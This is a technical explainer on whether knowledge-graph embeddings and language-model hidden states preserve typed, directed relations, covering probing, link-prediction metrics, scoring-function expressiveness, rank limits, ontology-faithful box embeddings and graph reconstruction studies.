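# Do Vector Representations Keep Structured Knowledge? Reconstruction Tests, Probes and Their Limits

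## What does it mean for vectors to keep a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for entities, such as people, cities or companies, and each edge runs from one node to another and is labelled with a relation, such as "capital of" or "employs". The phrase dates from 1972 or earlier but became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Wikidata and DBpedia are large public examples, and Amazon, eBay, LinkedIn and many other companies keep private ones. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, call the definition contentious and adopt a broad one, under which a knowledge graph is a graph of data meant to record and convey knowledge about the world.

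Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Engineers who want to use a knowledge graph in a neural network therefore usually turn its entities and relations into vectors first. A language model learns many of the same facts from ordinary text and also processes them as vectors. In either case, one can ask whether the vectors keep the graph, so that someone who had only the vectors could work out, for example, who employs whom. The answer depends on which part of the graph one means and on what counts as keeping it.

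### Triples, classes and rules

One fact in a knowledge graph is a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, in that order. Three triples make a graph small enough to keep in mind:

- (Ana, parent of, Ben)
- (Ben, parent of, Carl)
- (Carl, employs, Ana)

Each relation has a direction. Ana is Ben's parent, but swapping head and tail gives the false statement that Ben is Ana's parent. Each relation also has a type, such as parent or employer. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) defines a graph as a set of entities E, a set of relations R and a set of facts G ⊆ E × R × E. Three entities and two relations allow 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible triples, and the small graph contains three of them.

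Some of the other fifteen may also be true. Ben may well employ somebody too, for example. Real graphs have large gaps. Rossi and colleagues report that over 70% of the people in Freebase, a public graph widely used in research, have no known place of birth. Users therefore tend to read a graph under the open-world assumption, which means that a missing edge could be true or false. Many traditional databases instead use the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing as false.

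Many knowledge graphs come with an ontology, a formal statement of what their terms mean. An ontology sorts entities into classes, such as Person or City, and fixes which classes a relation can join. Suppose the ontology of the small graph puts the class Person at both ends of "parent of". Then Ana, Ben and Carl are people, although no triple records it. An ontology can also give relations logical properties. For example, "nearby" is symmetric, "part of" is transitive, and "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". If we add the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, then (Ana, grandparent of, Carl) follows from the first two triples. The deductive closure of a graph is the full set of facts that follow in this way, and *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) treats it as part of what an ontology contributes to a graph.

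### What a graph can lose

A conversion into vectors could damage any of these separately.

| Content | In the small graph | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| An entity | Ben and Carl are two people | Ben and Carl have become one node |
| The existence of a link | Something connects Carl and Ana | Carl and Ana look like strangers |
| Its direction | Carl is the head of "employs" | One of the two employs the other, but which? |
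| Its type | The link from Carl to Ana is "employs" | It might as well be "parent of" |
| An entity's class | Ana is a person | Ana might be a company |
| What follows from the facts | Ana is Carl's grandparent | All three triples come back, and the grandparent does not |

Without relation types, the small graph is a ring of arrows, Ana → Ben → Carl → Ana, in which every entity has the same position. With types but without directions, Ben can still be identified as the middle generation, but Ana the grandparent can't be told apart from Carl the grandchild. A test that only checks whether links exist is useless here, because every pair in this graph is linked and a procedure that always answers "yes, linked" gets a perfect score.

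### Embeddings and hidden states

An embedding is a vector that an algorithm has learned for an entity or relation (or for a graph node or a text). For a knowledge graph, the algorithm starts with random vectors and learns from the triples. It takes a true triple, such as (Ana, parent of, Ben), and corrupts it by swapping in another entity, which might give (Ana, parent of, Carl). A scoring function combines the vectors of each triple into a number for its plausibility, and the algorithm adjusts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher than the corrupted one. It repeats this many times across the graph's triples. Any structure in the resulting vectors is there because it helped to tell true triples from corrupted ones. The basic procedure has no separate step for classes or for the consequences of rules.

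A language model, by contrast, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Hidden states also depend on the surrounding text, so "Ana" has different ones in "Carl employs Ana" than in a recipe. This means there is no single vector for Ana, or for "employs" as a relation. The facts may have come from the training text, in which case the model's weights must somehow carry them, or they may appear only in the prompt. Before experimenters look for a graph, they have to choose which tokens to examine, and at which layer.

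### Every result involves a decoder

Nobody can read a triple off a list of numbers by eye. Every test needs a decoder, meaning any procedure that turns vectors back into entities, edges, labels or text. A decoder can be as plain as a rule that declares a link wherever two vectors lie close together, or as elaborate as a second neural network. For hidden states the usual choice is a probe: a small model that researchers train on frozen vectors to predict a chosen property of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the linear version as

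ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, the probe learns W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction, for instance a probability for each relation type. A nonlinear probe has extra layers and can pick up more complicated patterns.

Such a test measures the vector and the decoder together. If a probe fails to find the relation type, the type may be missing from the vector or the probe may be too weak. Barez and colleagues therefore count "this property is not encoded" among the conclusions that low accuracy cannot support.

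Successful reconstruction does not prove that the vectors keep the graph, either. If Ana, Ben and Carl are given random vectors, a decoder trained on the small graph can still return all three triples, because it only has to tell the vectors apart and can store the graph in its own parameters. Testing on separate data, as in *Conditional probing* (2021), guards against plain memorising. It does not settle whether a powerful decoder read the property from the vector or computed it from other information there. Researchers have developed control tasks and causal tests to address this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence on measurement its "Principle 0", which underlies its five other principles for inferring mechanisms inside neural networks.

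### Present, readable, used

Suppose a washing machine comes with a manual in Finnish, which the buyer can't read. The instructions for wool are present in the house, since somebody could extract them, but they are readable only to someone who knows Finnish. If a Finnish guest ignores the manual and washes a jumper by guesswork, the instructions are readable to the guest but not used.

A fact is present in the vectors if some decoder, however complex, could recover it. It is readable if a specified simple decoder, such as a linear probe, recovers it. It is used if the model relies on it.

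Saying only that a vector contains information about a property is a weak claim. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property, with no limit on the computation involved. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted, encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are no help to anyone who cannot break the cipher. In language models, the presence of information can also be nearly automatic. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) derives, under a very mild assumption, that the word vectors of a model such as BERT contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. By that standard, the vectors for "Carl employs Ana" almost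 certainly contain the triple, since the sentence does.

Xu and colleagues propose to fix a family V of permitted decoders and count only what those can extract:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the average log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) of the best decoder in V given the vector X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same loss for the best decoder without the vector. If V contains every possible decoder, the formula gives mutual information.

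A vector can contain information that a particular decoder cannot use. Suppose a vector stores the direction of a link in two coordinates, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signs match, the link runs from Ana to Ben; if they differ, it runs from Ben to Ana. An unrestricted decoder can compare the signs and get the direction right every time, which gains it one bit. A linear probe that outputs probabilities cannot achieve a lower log loss than it would by always answering 50%, so it gains zero bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

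Whether a model uses the information in a vector depends on what the rest of the model does with that vector. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, splits a model at the vector into an upstream part that produces it and a downstream part that turns it into output. On Harding's criteria, a set of hidden states represents a property only if the states carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the states can get the property wrong. Harding includes the third criterion because representation could not otherwise help to explain a model's mistakes.

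Even a toy model can carry information that doesn't affect its answer. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final hidden state equals Z. The model computes a score of 0 for the answer "0" and a score of Z − 2 for the answer "1". The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers "0", even though the correct answer can be worked out from that score. Hu and colleagues cite similar work on human vision, in which the category of a seen object was decodable across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

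A model may also use information that a simple probe misses, because the model's later layers are nonlinear. A probe's success or failure therefore does not establish whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the vector and see how the output changes. In a graph embedding, the scoring function takes the place of the later layers.

### Link prediction and its scores

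Most published scores for knowledge graph embeddings come from link prediction, a task developed because real graphs are incomplete. Given (Ana, parent of, ?), the model should name the missing entity. Researchers train the embeddings on some triples and hold back others as a test set. For each test triple, they hide the tail, score the triple with every entity in that position, and record the rank of the correct entity. Then they do the same with the head.

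The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank over all queries. Hits@k is the share of queries in which the correct entity ranks k-th or better. Suppose four queries put the correct entity at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 20. Then

MRR = (1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/20) / 4 ≈ 0.44,

while Hits@1 is 0.25 and Hits@10 is 0.75. If the last answer slips from rank 20 to rank 2,000, Hits@10 stays where it was and MRR falls only to about 0.43. The plain average of the ranks would jump from 7 to 502, and this sensitivity to outliers has led researchers to move away from it. The opposite fault bothers *Sem@K* (2023), which judges Hits@k unsuitable for comparing models because it ignores everything below rank k.

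Some queries have several right answers. In an example from Rossi and colleagues, the test triple is (Barack Obama, parent, Natasha Obama), and a model that ranks Malia Obama above Natasha is not wrong. The usual "filtered" rank therefore skips any entity that would complete another triple already in the graph. It cannot skip a true answer missing from the graph, so the results may underestimate a model. The treatment of ties also matters, because a model that gives every entity the same score achieves perfect results if the correct entity gets the best rank among those tied.

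A high link prediction score does not show that the vectors keep the graph, because link prediction tests facts that were absent from training. A lookup table of the training triples would reproduce the known graph exactly but be useless on the test set. The filtered rank, as *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023) describes it, compares only candidates that would form unseen triples. Vectors can also keep the graph and score poorly. If (Carl, employs, Ana) is held back from the small graph, nothing in the two parent triples suggests it, so vectors that keep both perfectly provide no basis for answering the query.

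Link prediction also omits part of the work of rebuilding a graph, because each query supplies the relation and one entity and always has a right answer. The test never includes (Ben, employs, ?), because the small graph has no triple that completes it, but a model given that query would still rank some entity first. A decoder that rebuilds the graph has to accept or reject each of the 18 possible triples, and it should reject every one in which Ben is the employer. Average scores can also mislead, because a few entities appear in a large share of the test triples, so a model can score well on those while performing poorly on most of the graph.

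### The families of test

The most direct alternative is a reconstruction test, in which a decoder rebuilds the edges from the embeddings and experimenters compare them with the original graph. Class tests check whether the embeddings, or predictions made from them, respect each entity's type. With a language model, researchers can ask for facts one at a time and assemble the answers into a graph. In inversion, they try to recover the whole input text from a vector. In probing, they search the model's hidden states for relation types learned in training, or for the links of a graph described in the prompt. In reversal tests, they ask for the same fact from both ends, such as whom Carl employs and who employs Ana.

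## Can vectors represent typed, directed relations at all?

The scoring function alone determines part of the answer. If no choice of vectors scores (Ana, parent of, Ben) above (Ben, parent of, Ana), more data and longer training can't help. Even when suitable vectors exist, training may not find them, so a proof about what a model can represent may show that the model must lose some information, but it can't show that a trained model has kept it.

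### Five scoring functions

TransE, from 2013, represents a relation as a vector r that is added to the head's vector h. If the relation holds, the sum should equal the tail's vector t, and the score falls as the distance between h + r and t grows. RotatE rotates h instead. Its vectors contain complex numbers, and each coordinate of r has absolute value 1, so multiplying by it rotates the matching coordinate of h.

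The other three models multiply instead of measuring a distance. RESCAL gives every relation a full matrix M, which can combine any coordinate of the head with any coordinate of the tail. DistMult keeps only the diagonal of that matrix. ComplEx has the same form as DistMult but uses complex numbers and replaces the tail with its conjugate (written t̄), which has the sign of the imaginary part flipped.

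| Model | Score | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Inverse | Composed | One-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | only if r = 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RESCAL | hᵀ M t | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| ComplEx | Re(Σ hᵢ rᵢ t̄ᵢ) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

"Parent of" is asymmetric, two such links compose into "grandparent of", and a parent with several children makes the relation one-to-many. The entries draw on *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) and *BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020). *BoxE* gives a "no" for composition to TuckER, a later model than RESCAL, and the same "no" applies to RESCAL because it is a special case of TuckER.

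Steps and turns compose because each one determines the tail's position, so two in a row determine the position of the last entity. A high product doesn't determine the tail's position, so many tails can score highly with Ana at once. This suits parents of several children, but it also means that two high scores in a row imply nothing about a third.

### The small graph, model by model

TransE fits the graph on a line with Ana at 0, Ben at 1 and Carl at 2, where "parent of" is +1 and "employs" is −2. The three true triples have distance 0 and the other fifteen do not. If "grandparent of" is two parent steps, or +2, then (Ana, grandparent of, Carl) also has distance 0.

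If Ana has a second child, Dan, he must also sit at 0 + 1 = 1, the same point as Ben. Extra dimensions don't help, because Ana's vector plus the vector for "parent of" is a single point however many coordinates it has. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (Zeng and Zhu, 2025) lists this among TransE's limitations. In practice the distances need not be exactly zero, so Ben and Dan can have different vectors, but both must still be close to that point to score highly, however much they differ in other ways.

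The loop in the graph causes a less familiar problem. Two "parent of" steps lead from Ana to Carl and "employs" leads back, so an exact fit requires the "employs" vector to equal minus two times the "parent of" vector, again in any number of dimensions. This makes "employs" the inverse of "grandparent of". If we add a second family in which Dora is the parent of Eli and Eli is the parent of Finn, TransE gives a perfect score to (Finn, employs, Dora), even though that triple isn't in the graph. RotatE has the same problem, with rotation angles in place of vectors.

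*Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) explains why an additive step can represent some relations outside toy examples. It starts from the finding that the vectors for "man" and "king" differ by about as much, and in the same direction, as those for "woman" and "queen". It traces this to a shared change in the words that tend to appear nearby, and derives an additive step for relations that have such a change. Some relations don't have one. For example, the nearby words that distinguish "engine" from "car" are unlikely to resemble those that distinguish "seats" from "bus".

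DistMult cannot represent the direction of a relation, because the order of the factors in hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ does not affect the product. (Ana, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, parent of, Ana) therefore have the same score for every choice of vectors. The score can still reflect whether a link exists and what type it is, but not which person is the parent.

ComplEx separates the two with a single complex dimension. Let Ana be 1, Ben be i and "parent of" be i. The forward score is Re(1 · i · (−i)) = +1 and the reversed score is Re(i · i · 1) = −1. Trouillon, Dance and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization*, show that the real part of a relation's vector produces the symmetric part of its scores and the imaginary part produces the antisymmetric part, so training can mix the two as each relation requires. The whole graph fits in two complex dimensions, one per relation:

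- Ana = (1, i), Ben = (i, 0), Carl = (−1, 1)
- "parent of" = (i, 0), "employs" = (0, i)

The three true triples score 1, and the other fifteen score 0 or −1.

A model that cannot represent a relation's direction can score almost as well on the usual benchmark, link prediction, as one that can. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025) reports results for DistMult, which scores a relation the same in both directions, and ComplEx, which can tell them apart. Both used 200 real numbers per entity. On a subset of Freebase and three biomedical graphs, DistMult's MRR was 0.304, 0.250, 0.792 and 0.302, and ComplEx's was 0.303, 0.249, 0.792 and 0.301. A likely reason is that a symmetric score does harm only where the same entities can fill both roles. In a search for Ana's children, DistMult confuses them with her parents. It has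 no such problem in a search for the diseases that a drug treats, since no disease treats a drug.

### Patterns that clash

A "yes" in the table covers one pattern at a time. Abboud and colleagues point out that two instances of the same pattern can interfere. In family terms, a parent's mother-link and a parent's father-link both lead to a grandchild:

- parent of, then mother of, gives grandparent of
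- parent of, then father of, gives grandparent of

TransE can satisfy either rule alone, but satisfying both requires parent + mother = parent + father, which makes "mother of" and "father of" the same vector and removes the difference in type. Multiplicative models have a similar problem with hierarchies. They can express "every mother is a parent" or "every father is a parent", but expressing both implies that every mother is a father or every father is a mother.

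These are failures to enforce a rule across all possible entities. A multiplicative model may still store a particular list of mothers, fathers and parents correctly.

### Fully expressive models and their dimensions

Full expressiveness is a separate property. A model is fully expressive if, for any sets of true and false triples, some setting of its parameters classifies all of them correctly. TransE, RotatE and DistMult are not fully expressive, but RESCAL and ComplEx are, given enough dimensions.

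The two-dimensional fit above is a small version of the proof for ComplEx. Trouillon and colleagues first prove that one relation among n entities always fits in n complex dimensions. They then give each of the m relations its own block of n dimensions and fill the rest of its vector with zeros, which takes n × m dimensions. SimplE, another multiplying model, gives each entity a head vector and a tail vector, and each relation a forward vector and an inverse vector. According to *TuckER* (2019), the proof for SimplE requires n × m or γ + 1 dimensions, whichever is smaller, where γ is the number of true triples. For the small graph, that means 6 dimensions for ComplEx and 4 for SimplE.

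FB15k-237, the Freebase subset in the comparison above, has 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training triples. To store the training set, the proofs use about 3.4 million dimensions for ComplEx and 272,116 for SimplE, whereas researchers commonly use between a hundred and a thousand. The proofs for BoxE and *ExpressivE* (2022), which represent relations as regions of space, also use on the order of n × m dimensions. All of these figures are upper bounds on the dimensions needed. *TuckER* argues that real graphs should need far fewer because their triples follow patterns, without which nobody could predict a missing triple.

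A model can also be fully expressive when its entity vectors contain no structure. TuckER scores triples with a block of weights that all entities and relations share. Hogan and colleagues observe that it is trivially fully expressive with n dimensions for entities and m for relations, because each entity's vector can have a 1 in its own slot and 0 elsewhere while the shared block stores the entire graph. Such vectors only identify the entities, like the random vectors from which a trained decoder could still return the small graph.

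The property also doesn't guarantee that a model can enforce rules. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) proves that SimplE cannot enforce a non-trivial subsumption, such as the rule that every parent is a relative when some relatives are not parents.

### Triangles and the choice of decoder

In 2020, a dispute arose over how many dimensions are needed to represent ordinary networks, whose links have no type or direction. In social networks, most people have few links, but those links form many triangles because two friends of one person are often friends with each other. Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, studied a model in which each of n nodes has one vector, and two nodes link with a probability equal to the dot product of their vectors, cut off below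 0 and above 1. For such a model to produce at least Δn triangles among nodes with at most c expected links each, where c and Δ are fixed, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as n / log² n, which is nearly in proportion to the number of nodes.

The argument is easiest to follow when all vectors have the same length L. No dot product can exceed L², so short vectors make links improbable and triangles rarer still. Counting triangles gives L ≥ √Δ / c. But a node with few links must have a dot product near or below zero with almost every other node. The network thus needs n vectors that are reasonably long and almost all at right angles to each other, or further apart, and a small space has no room for them. The formal step is a lemma about the table M of all dot products:

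rank(M) ≥ (Σ Mᵢᵢ)² / Σ Mᵢⱼ².

The numerator is n²L⁴. Because the degrees are low, the denominator is at most roughly cn(L⁴ + 1), so the rank grows with n. The log² n comes from the general proof, which covers vectors of unequal length.

In experiments with 100-dimensional embeddings of a physics co-authorship network, triangles among low-degree nodes were 100 to 1,000 times too rare. The total number of triangles was about right, so checking only the total would have missed this shortage.

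Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020), in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks*, replied that the result depends on the decoder. They kept the cut-off but gave each node two vectors, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second. This removes a limit of using one vector per node, which is that the negative dot products in the table can never outweigh the positive ones. The negative dot products can then be arbitrarily large, and the cut-off turns them all into zeros.

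Their construction for separate triangles needs three dimensions, whether the network has ten triangles or a million. Place the nodes on a line, with the three members of each triangle almost at the same point and different triangles more than 2 apart. A node at x gets the first vector (2 − x², 2x, −1) and the second vector (1, x, x²). For nodes at x and y, the product of a first and a second vector is then

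2 − (x − y)²,

which is close to 2 within a triangle and negative between triangles. After the cut-off, these become 1 and 0.

A similar trick uses 2c + 1 dimensions to represent any network in which no node has more than c links. It places the nodes on a line in any order and gives each node a polynomial that is positive at its neighbours and negative at every other node. Each neighbour adds at most two changes of sign, so degree 2c is enough. The polynomial's 2c + 1 coefficients form the node's first vector, and powers of the node's position form its second. Chanpuriya and colleagues used an optimisation method to find even smaller exact representations of eleven real networks, including one with 16 dimensions for a citation network of 2,708 papers.

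Both theorems are correct, but they apply to different decoders. The first does not cover the multiplying models for knowledge graphs, because a relation's vector can contain negative numbers and so make the negative scores as large as necessary. The reply offers little to anyone who wants vectors with meaningful geometry, since its polynomial construction comes close to listing each node's neighbours as coefficients. Chanpuriya and colleagues warn that an exact fit may reflect only the graph's low maximum degree, and in their first experiments the exact embeddings performed poorly when other programs used them to classify nodes.

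### Rank limits in knowledge graphs

Badreddine and colleagues extended this work to typed, directed graphs. Their results cover any model that turns the head and relation into one query vector and takes its dot product with every entity's vector. These models include RESCAL, DistMult, ComplEx and most neural models, however large the network that produces the query. If the vectors have d dimensions, the list of scores for all n entities lies in a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of possible score lists.

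Three entities embedded in one dimension at −2, −0.5 and 3 can be ranked in only two of the six possible orders. A positive query ranks them from largest to smallest and a negative query from smallest to largest, so the entity at −0.5 can never come first.

The number of dimensions a graph needs depends on what the scores have to do. Producing every possible ranking of n entities takes at least n − 1 dimensions, and producing every possible pattern of positive and negative scores takes at least n. A particular graph may need far fewer, depending on its sign rank, which is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with positive entries for the true triples and negative entries for the false ones. Correct signs require at least that many dimensions, and correct rankings at least one fewer. If all true answers to a query must share one score and all false answers another, the relevant quantity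 is the ordinary rank, which is usually far larger. Trouillon and colleagues give the example of "married to". For n people in couples, the table has rank n but sign rank 3, and ComplEx can represent it in at most 6 dimensions for any n.

Computing the sign rank is NP-hard, so Badreddine and colleagues adapt the 2c + 1 bound, with c now the largest number of tails that any one head and relation share. A good ordering of the entities puts many of those tails side by side, which saves sign changes and lowers the bound:

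| Graph | Entities | Largest number of tails, c | 2c + 1 | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

These figures are upper limits on how many dimensions are necessary, so they don't prove that 200 or 1,000 are too few. Even with that many dimensions, DistMult cannot use the construction for a directed relation, and Badreddine and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would easily find solutions of this kind, which occupy narrow regions of the parameter space.

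The proposed remedy changes the last step. The model computes several sets of probabilities over the entities instead of one, each from a differently transformed copy of the query, and averages them with learned weights. On ogbl-biokg, with 1,000 dimensions and four sets, DistMult's MRR rose from 0.801 to 0.837. A single set with the extra transformation reached 0.821, so more than half of that improvement came from a stronger query network and not from overcoming the rank limit. The three larger graphs generally benefited, while FB15k-237 showed no consistent gain, which is expected if the limit matters mainly for large, dense graphs.

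### Embeddings that are faithful to an ontology

Ontology researchers have a stricter standard. They start from a knowledge base, meaning facts plus rules, and compare the statements that hold in the geometry with those that follow from the knowledge base. Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *BoxLitE*, work with three conditions:

- An embedding is weakly faithful if everything true in its geometry is consistent with the knowledge base.
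- It is entailed if everything that follows from the knowledge base is true in its geometry.
- It is strongly faithful if everything true in its geometry also follows from the knowledge base.

The triple (Ben, employs, Carl) is consistent with the small graph but does not follow from it. A weakly faithful embedding can therefore make it true, but a strongly faithful one cannot. An embedding that is both entailed and strongly faithful satisfies exactly what the knowledge base implies.

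BoxLitE builds on BoxE. Each entity has a position and a second vector, its bump, which shifts whatever entity it appears with. Each class is a box, and each relation has a head box, a tail box and a bump box. (Carl, employs, Ana) is true if

- Carl's position plus Ana's bump lies in the head box of "employs",
- Ana's position plus Carl's bump lies in its tail box, and
- both bumps lie in its bump box.

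Separate head and tail boxes represent direction. The bumps prevent the model from pairing every head with every tail. Without them, Ana and Ben would lie in the head box of "parent of" and Ben and Carl in the tail box, which would make Ana a parent of Carl and Ben a parent of himself.

Rules are represented by placing boxes inside other boxes. If the three boxes of "parent of" lie inside those of "relative of", every parent is a relative. Swapping a relation's head and tail boxes gives its inverse. The class of all parents is the head box of "parent of", widened to allow for the bumps. Placing this widened box inside the box for Person makes Ana and Ben people. Negation is harder to represent because the space outside a box is not convex (a straight line between two outside points can cross the box). BoxLitE uses a second box as the complement, so some statements about class membership are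 neither true nor false.

The main theorem covers every consistent knowledge base in DL-Lite^H, a simple ontology language. For each one there is a BoxLitE embedding that is entailed and strongly faithful. The proof constructs a standard logical model in which a statement is true only if it follows from the knowledge base, and then translates that model into boxes. With C classes, R relations and I entities, the embedding needs at most

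C + R(2 + I + 2R)

dimensions. The small graph with the single class Person comes to 1 + 2(2 + 3 + 4) = 19.

Training gives a weaker guarantee than the existence proof. Lourenço and colleagues write the rules as linear constraints, so every solution the optimiser may return obeys them, and they include the facts in the objective it minimises. With enough dimensions and without the additional penalty terms, the best solution also satisfies the facts and is weakly faithful, but it may contain any number of extra triples that are merely consistent with the facts and rules. The penalties are meant to limit these extras. On the smallest test graph, removing the penalty on the size of the class, head and tail boxes cut the MRR from 0.720 to 0.249.

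The language also has no rules that chain relations, so it cannot express that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It does not allow "and" in the condition of a rule, as in "a parent who is male is a father", because the corresponding constraint on the boxes would not be convex and the optimiser could no longer guarantee a best solution.

The experiments used four samples of a family dataset, each with 155 to 895 people. Every test triple followed logically from the training facts and the rules. BoxLitE had a higher MRR than RotatE and ComplEx on all four samples, but BoxE, which had no access to the rules, scored higher than BoxLitE on three. The largest difference was 0.894 to 0.433. Lourenço and colleagues suspect that BoxLitE did worse because their search for good settings was cruder. A triple can also satisfy all its boxes, and so be true in the geometry, but still rank below wrong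 candidates that lie deeper inside the boxes.

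## Can a graph be rebuilt from its embeddings?

An existence proof doesn't establish what an embedding contains after ordinary training. To find out, researchers can rebuild the graph from the trained vectors and count the errors. Most such studies use node embeddings, which give every node a vector and ignore relation types. These studies test whether the vectors record which nodes are linked and, in some cases, in which direction.

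### The procedure

Goyal and Ferrara (2017), in *Graph Embedding Techniques, Applications, and Performance*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train an embedding on the complete graph.
2. Use a decoder to give every pair of nodes a score.
3. Keep the pairs that score above a threshold, or the k pairs with the highest scores.
4. Compare these pairs with the original edges.

Unlike link prediction, this test hides no edges during training.

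Some methods decode a graph by taking the dot product of two nodes' vectors, and others use the distance between them. SDNE compresses each node's list of links into a vector with one neural network and expands it with a second, which can itself store part of the graph. Goyal and Ferrara describe a graph with two groups, in which every node links to all of the other group and to none of its own. SDNE places each group's nodes together and still rebuilds the graph perfectly, because its weights store the two-group pattern. The vectors alone would show that there are two groups, but not whether the links run within them or between them.

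The standard measures of reconstruction are precision at k and mean average precision (MAP). Precision at k is the share of the k highest-scoring node pairs that are real edges. For MAP, each node's average precision is found by ranking the other nodes by score and averaging the precision at every rank that holds a real neighbour. MAP is the mean of these values over all nodes. A node whose two neighbours come at ranks 1 and 4 has an average precision of (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. *Benchmarks for Graph Embedding Evaluation* (2019) describes precision at k as a global measure and MAP as a local one, and notes that the two are often uncorrelated.

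The small graph of Ana, Ben and Carl shows how they can disagree. Suppose a decoder gives its six possible directed links these scores:

| Possible link | Score | In the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana → Ben | 0.9 | yes |
| Ana → Carl | 0.8 | no |
| Ben → Carl | 0.7 | yes |
| Ben → Ana | 0.6 | no |
| Carl → Ana | 0.3 | yes |
| Carl → Ben | 0.2 | no |

For each person, the real link ranks above the false one, so MAP is a perfect 1, but precision at 3 is 2/3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts two real links and two false ones and misses Carl → Ana, and no other threshold classifies all six links correctly. Badreddine and colleagues call it ranking reconstruction when a model scores the true answers to every query above the false ones. They call it sign reconstruction when a fixed cut-off also separates the true answers from the false ones, and only this recovers the graph.

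MAP can also be high when edges are missing. In Goyal and Ferrara's formula, a node's average covers only the real neighbours that appear in the decoder's list. If a threshold shortens the list, the real neighbours it removes do not lower the score. For example, a node with ten neighbours scores 1 if the decoder keeps one of them and nothing else.

Goyal and Ferrara tested 128-dimensional embeddings on social, collaboration and protein networks. They scored random samples of 1,024 nodes because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. SDNE rebuilt all the networks well, as did HOPE, a matrix factorisation method. Node2vec, which learns from random walks, had low reconstruction precision but predicted the nodes' labels best. Extra dimensions nearly always improved reconstruction, but they did not improve link prediction on two networks.

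### RESTORE

In *RESTORE*, Yip, Ravuru and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to the CommonSense Knowledge Graph, which merges seven sources, including ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, into about 2.2 million nodes and 6 million edges. For each of 5,703 words, such as "smartphone", they extracted everything within one, two or three hops and trained a separate embedding on each subgraph, rather than one on the whole graph. The average subgraph had 4 nodes and 3 edges at one hop, 215 nodes and 250 edges at two, and 6,212 nodes and 16,595 edges at three.

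They compared five methods:

- HOPE factorises a table of how strongly directed paths connect each pair of nodes.
- Laplacian Eigenmaps places linked nodes close together.
- Locally Linear Embedding (LLE) approximates each node's vector by a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors.
- Node2vec gives similar vectors to nodes that appear near each other on random walks.
- SDNE uses the pair of neural networks described above.

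| Method | MAP, 1 hop | MAP, 2 hops | MAP, 3 hops | Added edges, 3 hops | Missing edges, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 110,450 | 1 |
| SDNE | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 90,141 | 19,905 |
| LLE | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 162,860 | 7 |
| Node2vec | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 145,416 | 2,265 |
| Laplacian Eigenmaps | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 155,256 | 21 |

HOPE was best at one hop, and SDNE was best at two and three. All five methods did worse as the subgraphs grew. The vectors also grew, from 2 dimensions to 64 and then 128, but not in proportion to the subgraphs. The average subgraph had about 2 nodes per dimension at one hop and 49 at three.

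The last two columns, which are averages per subgraph, show how little the rebuilt graphs resemble the originals. At three hops, HOPE recovered nearly all of the 16,595 real edges but added 110,450 that do not exist, so only about 13% of the edges it returned are real. That share is still some 300 times what random selection would give, because only 0.04% of the roughly 38.6 million ordered pairs among the 6,212 nodes are edges. In a sparse graph, a decoder can correctly reject more than 99% of the pairs and still return mostly false edges.

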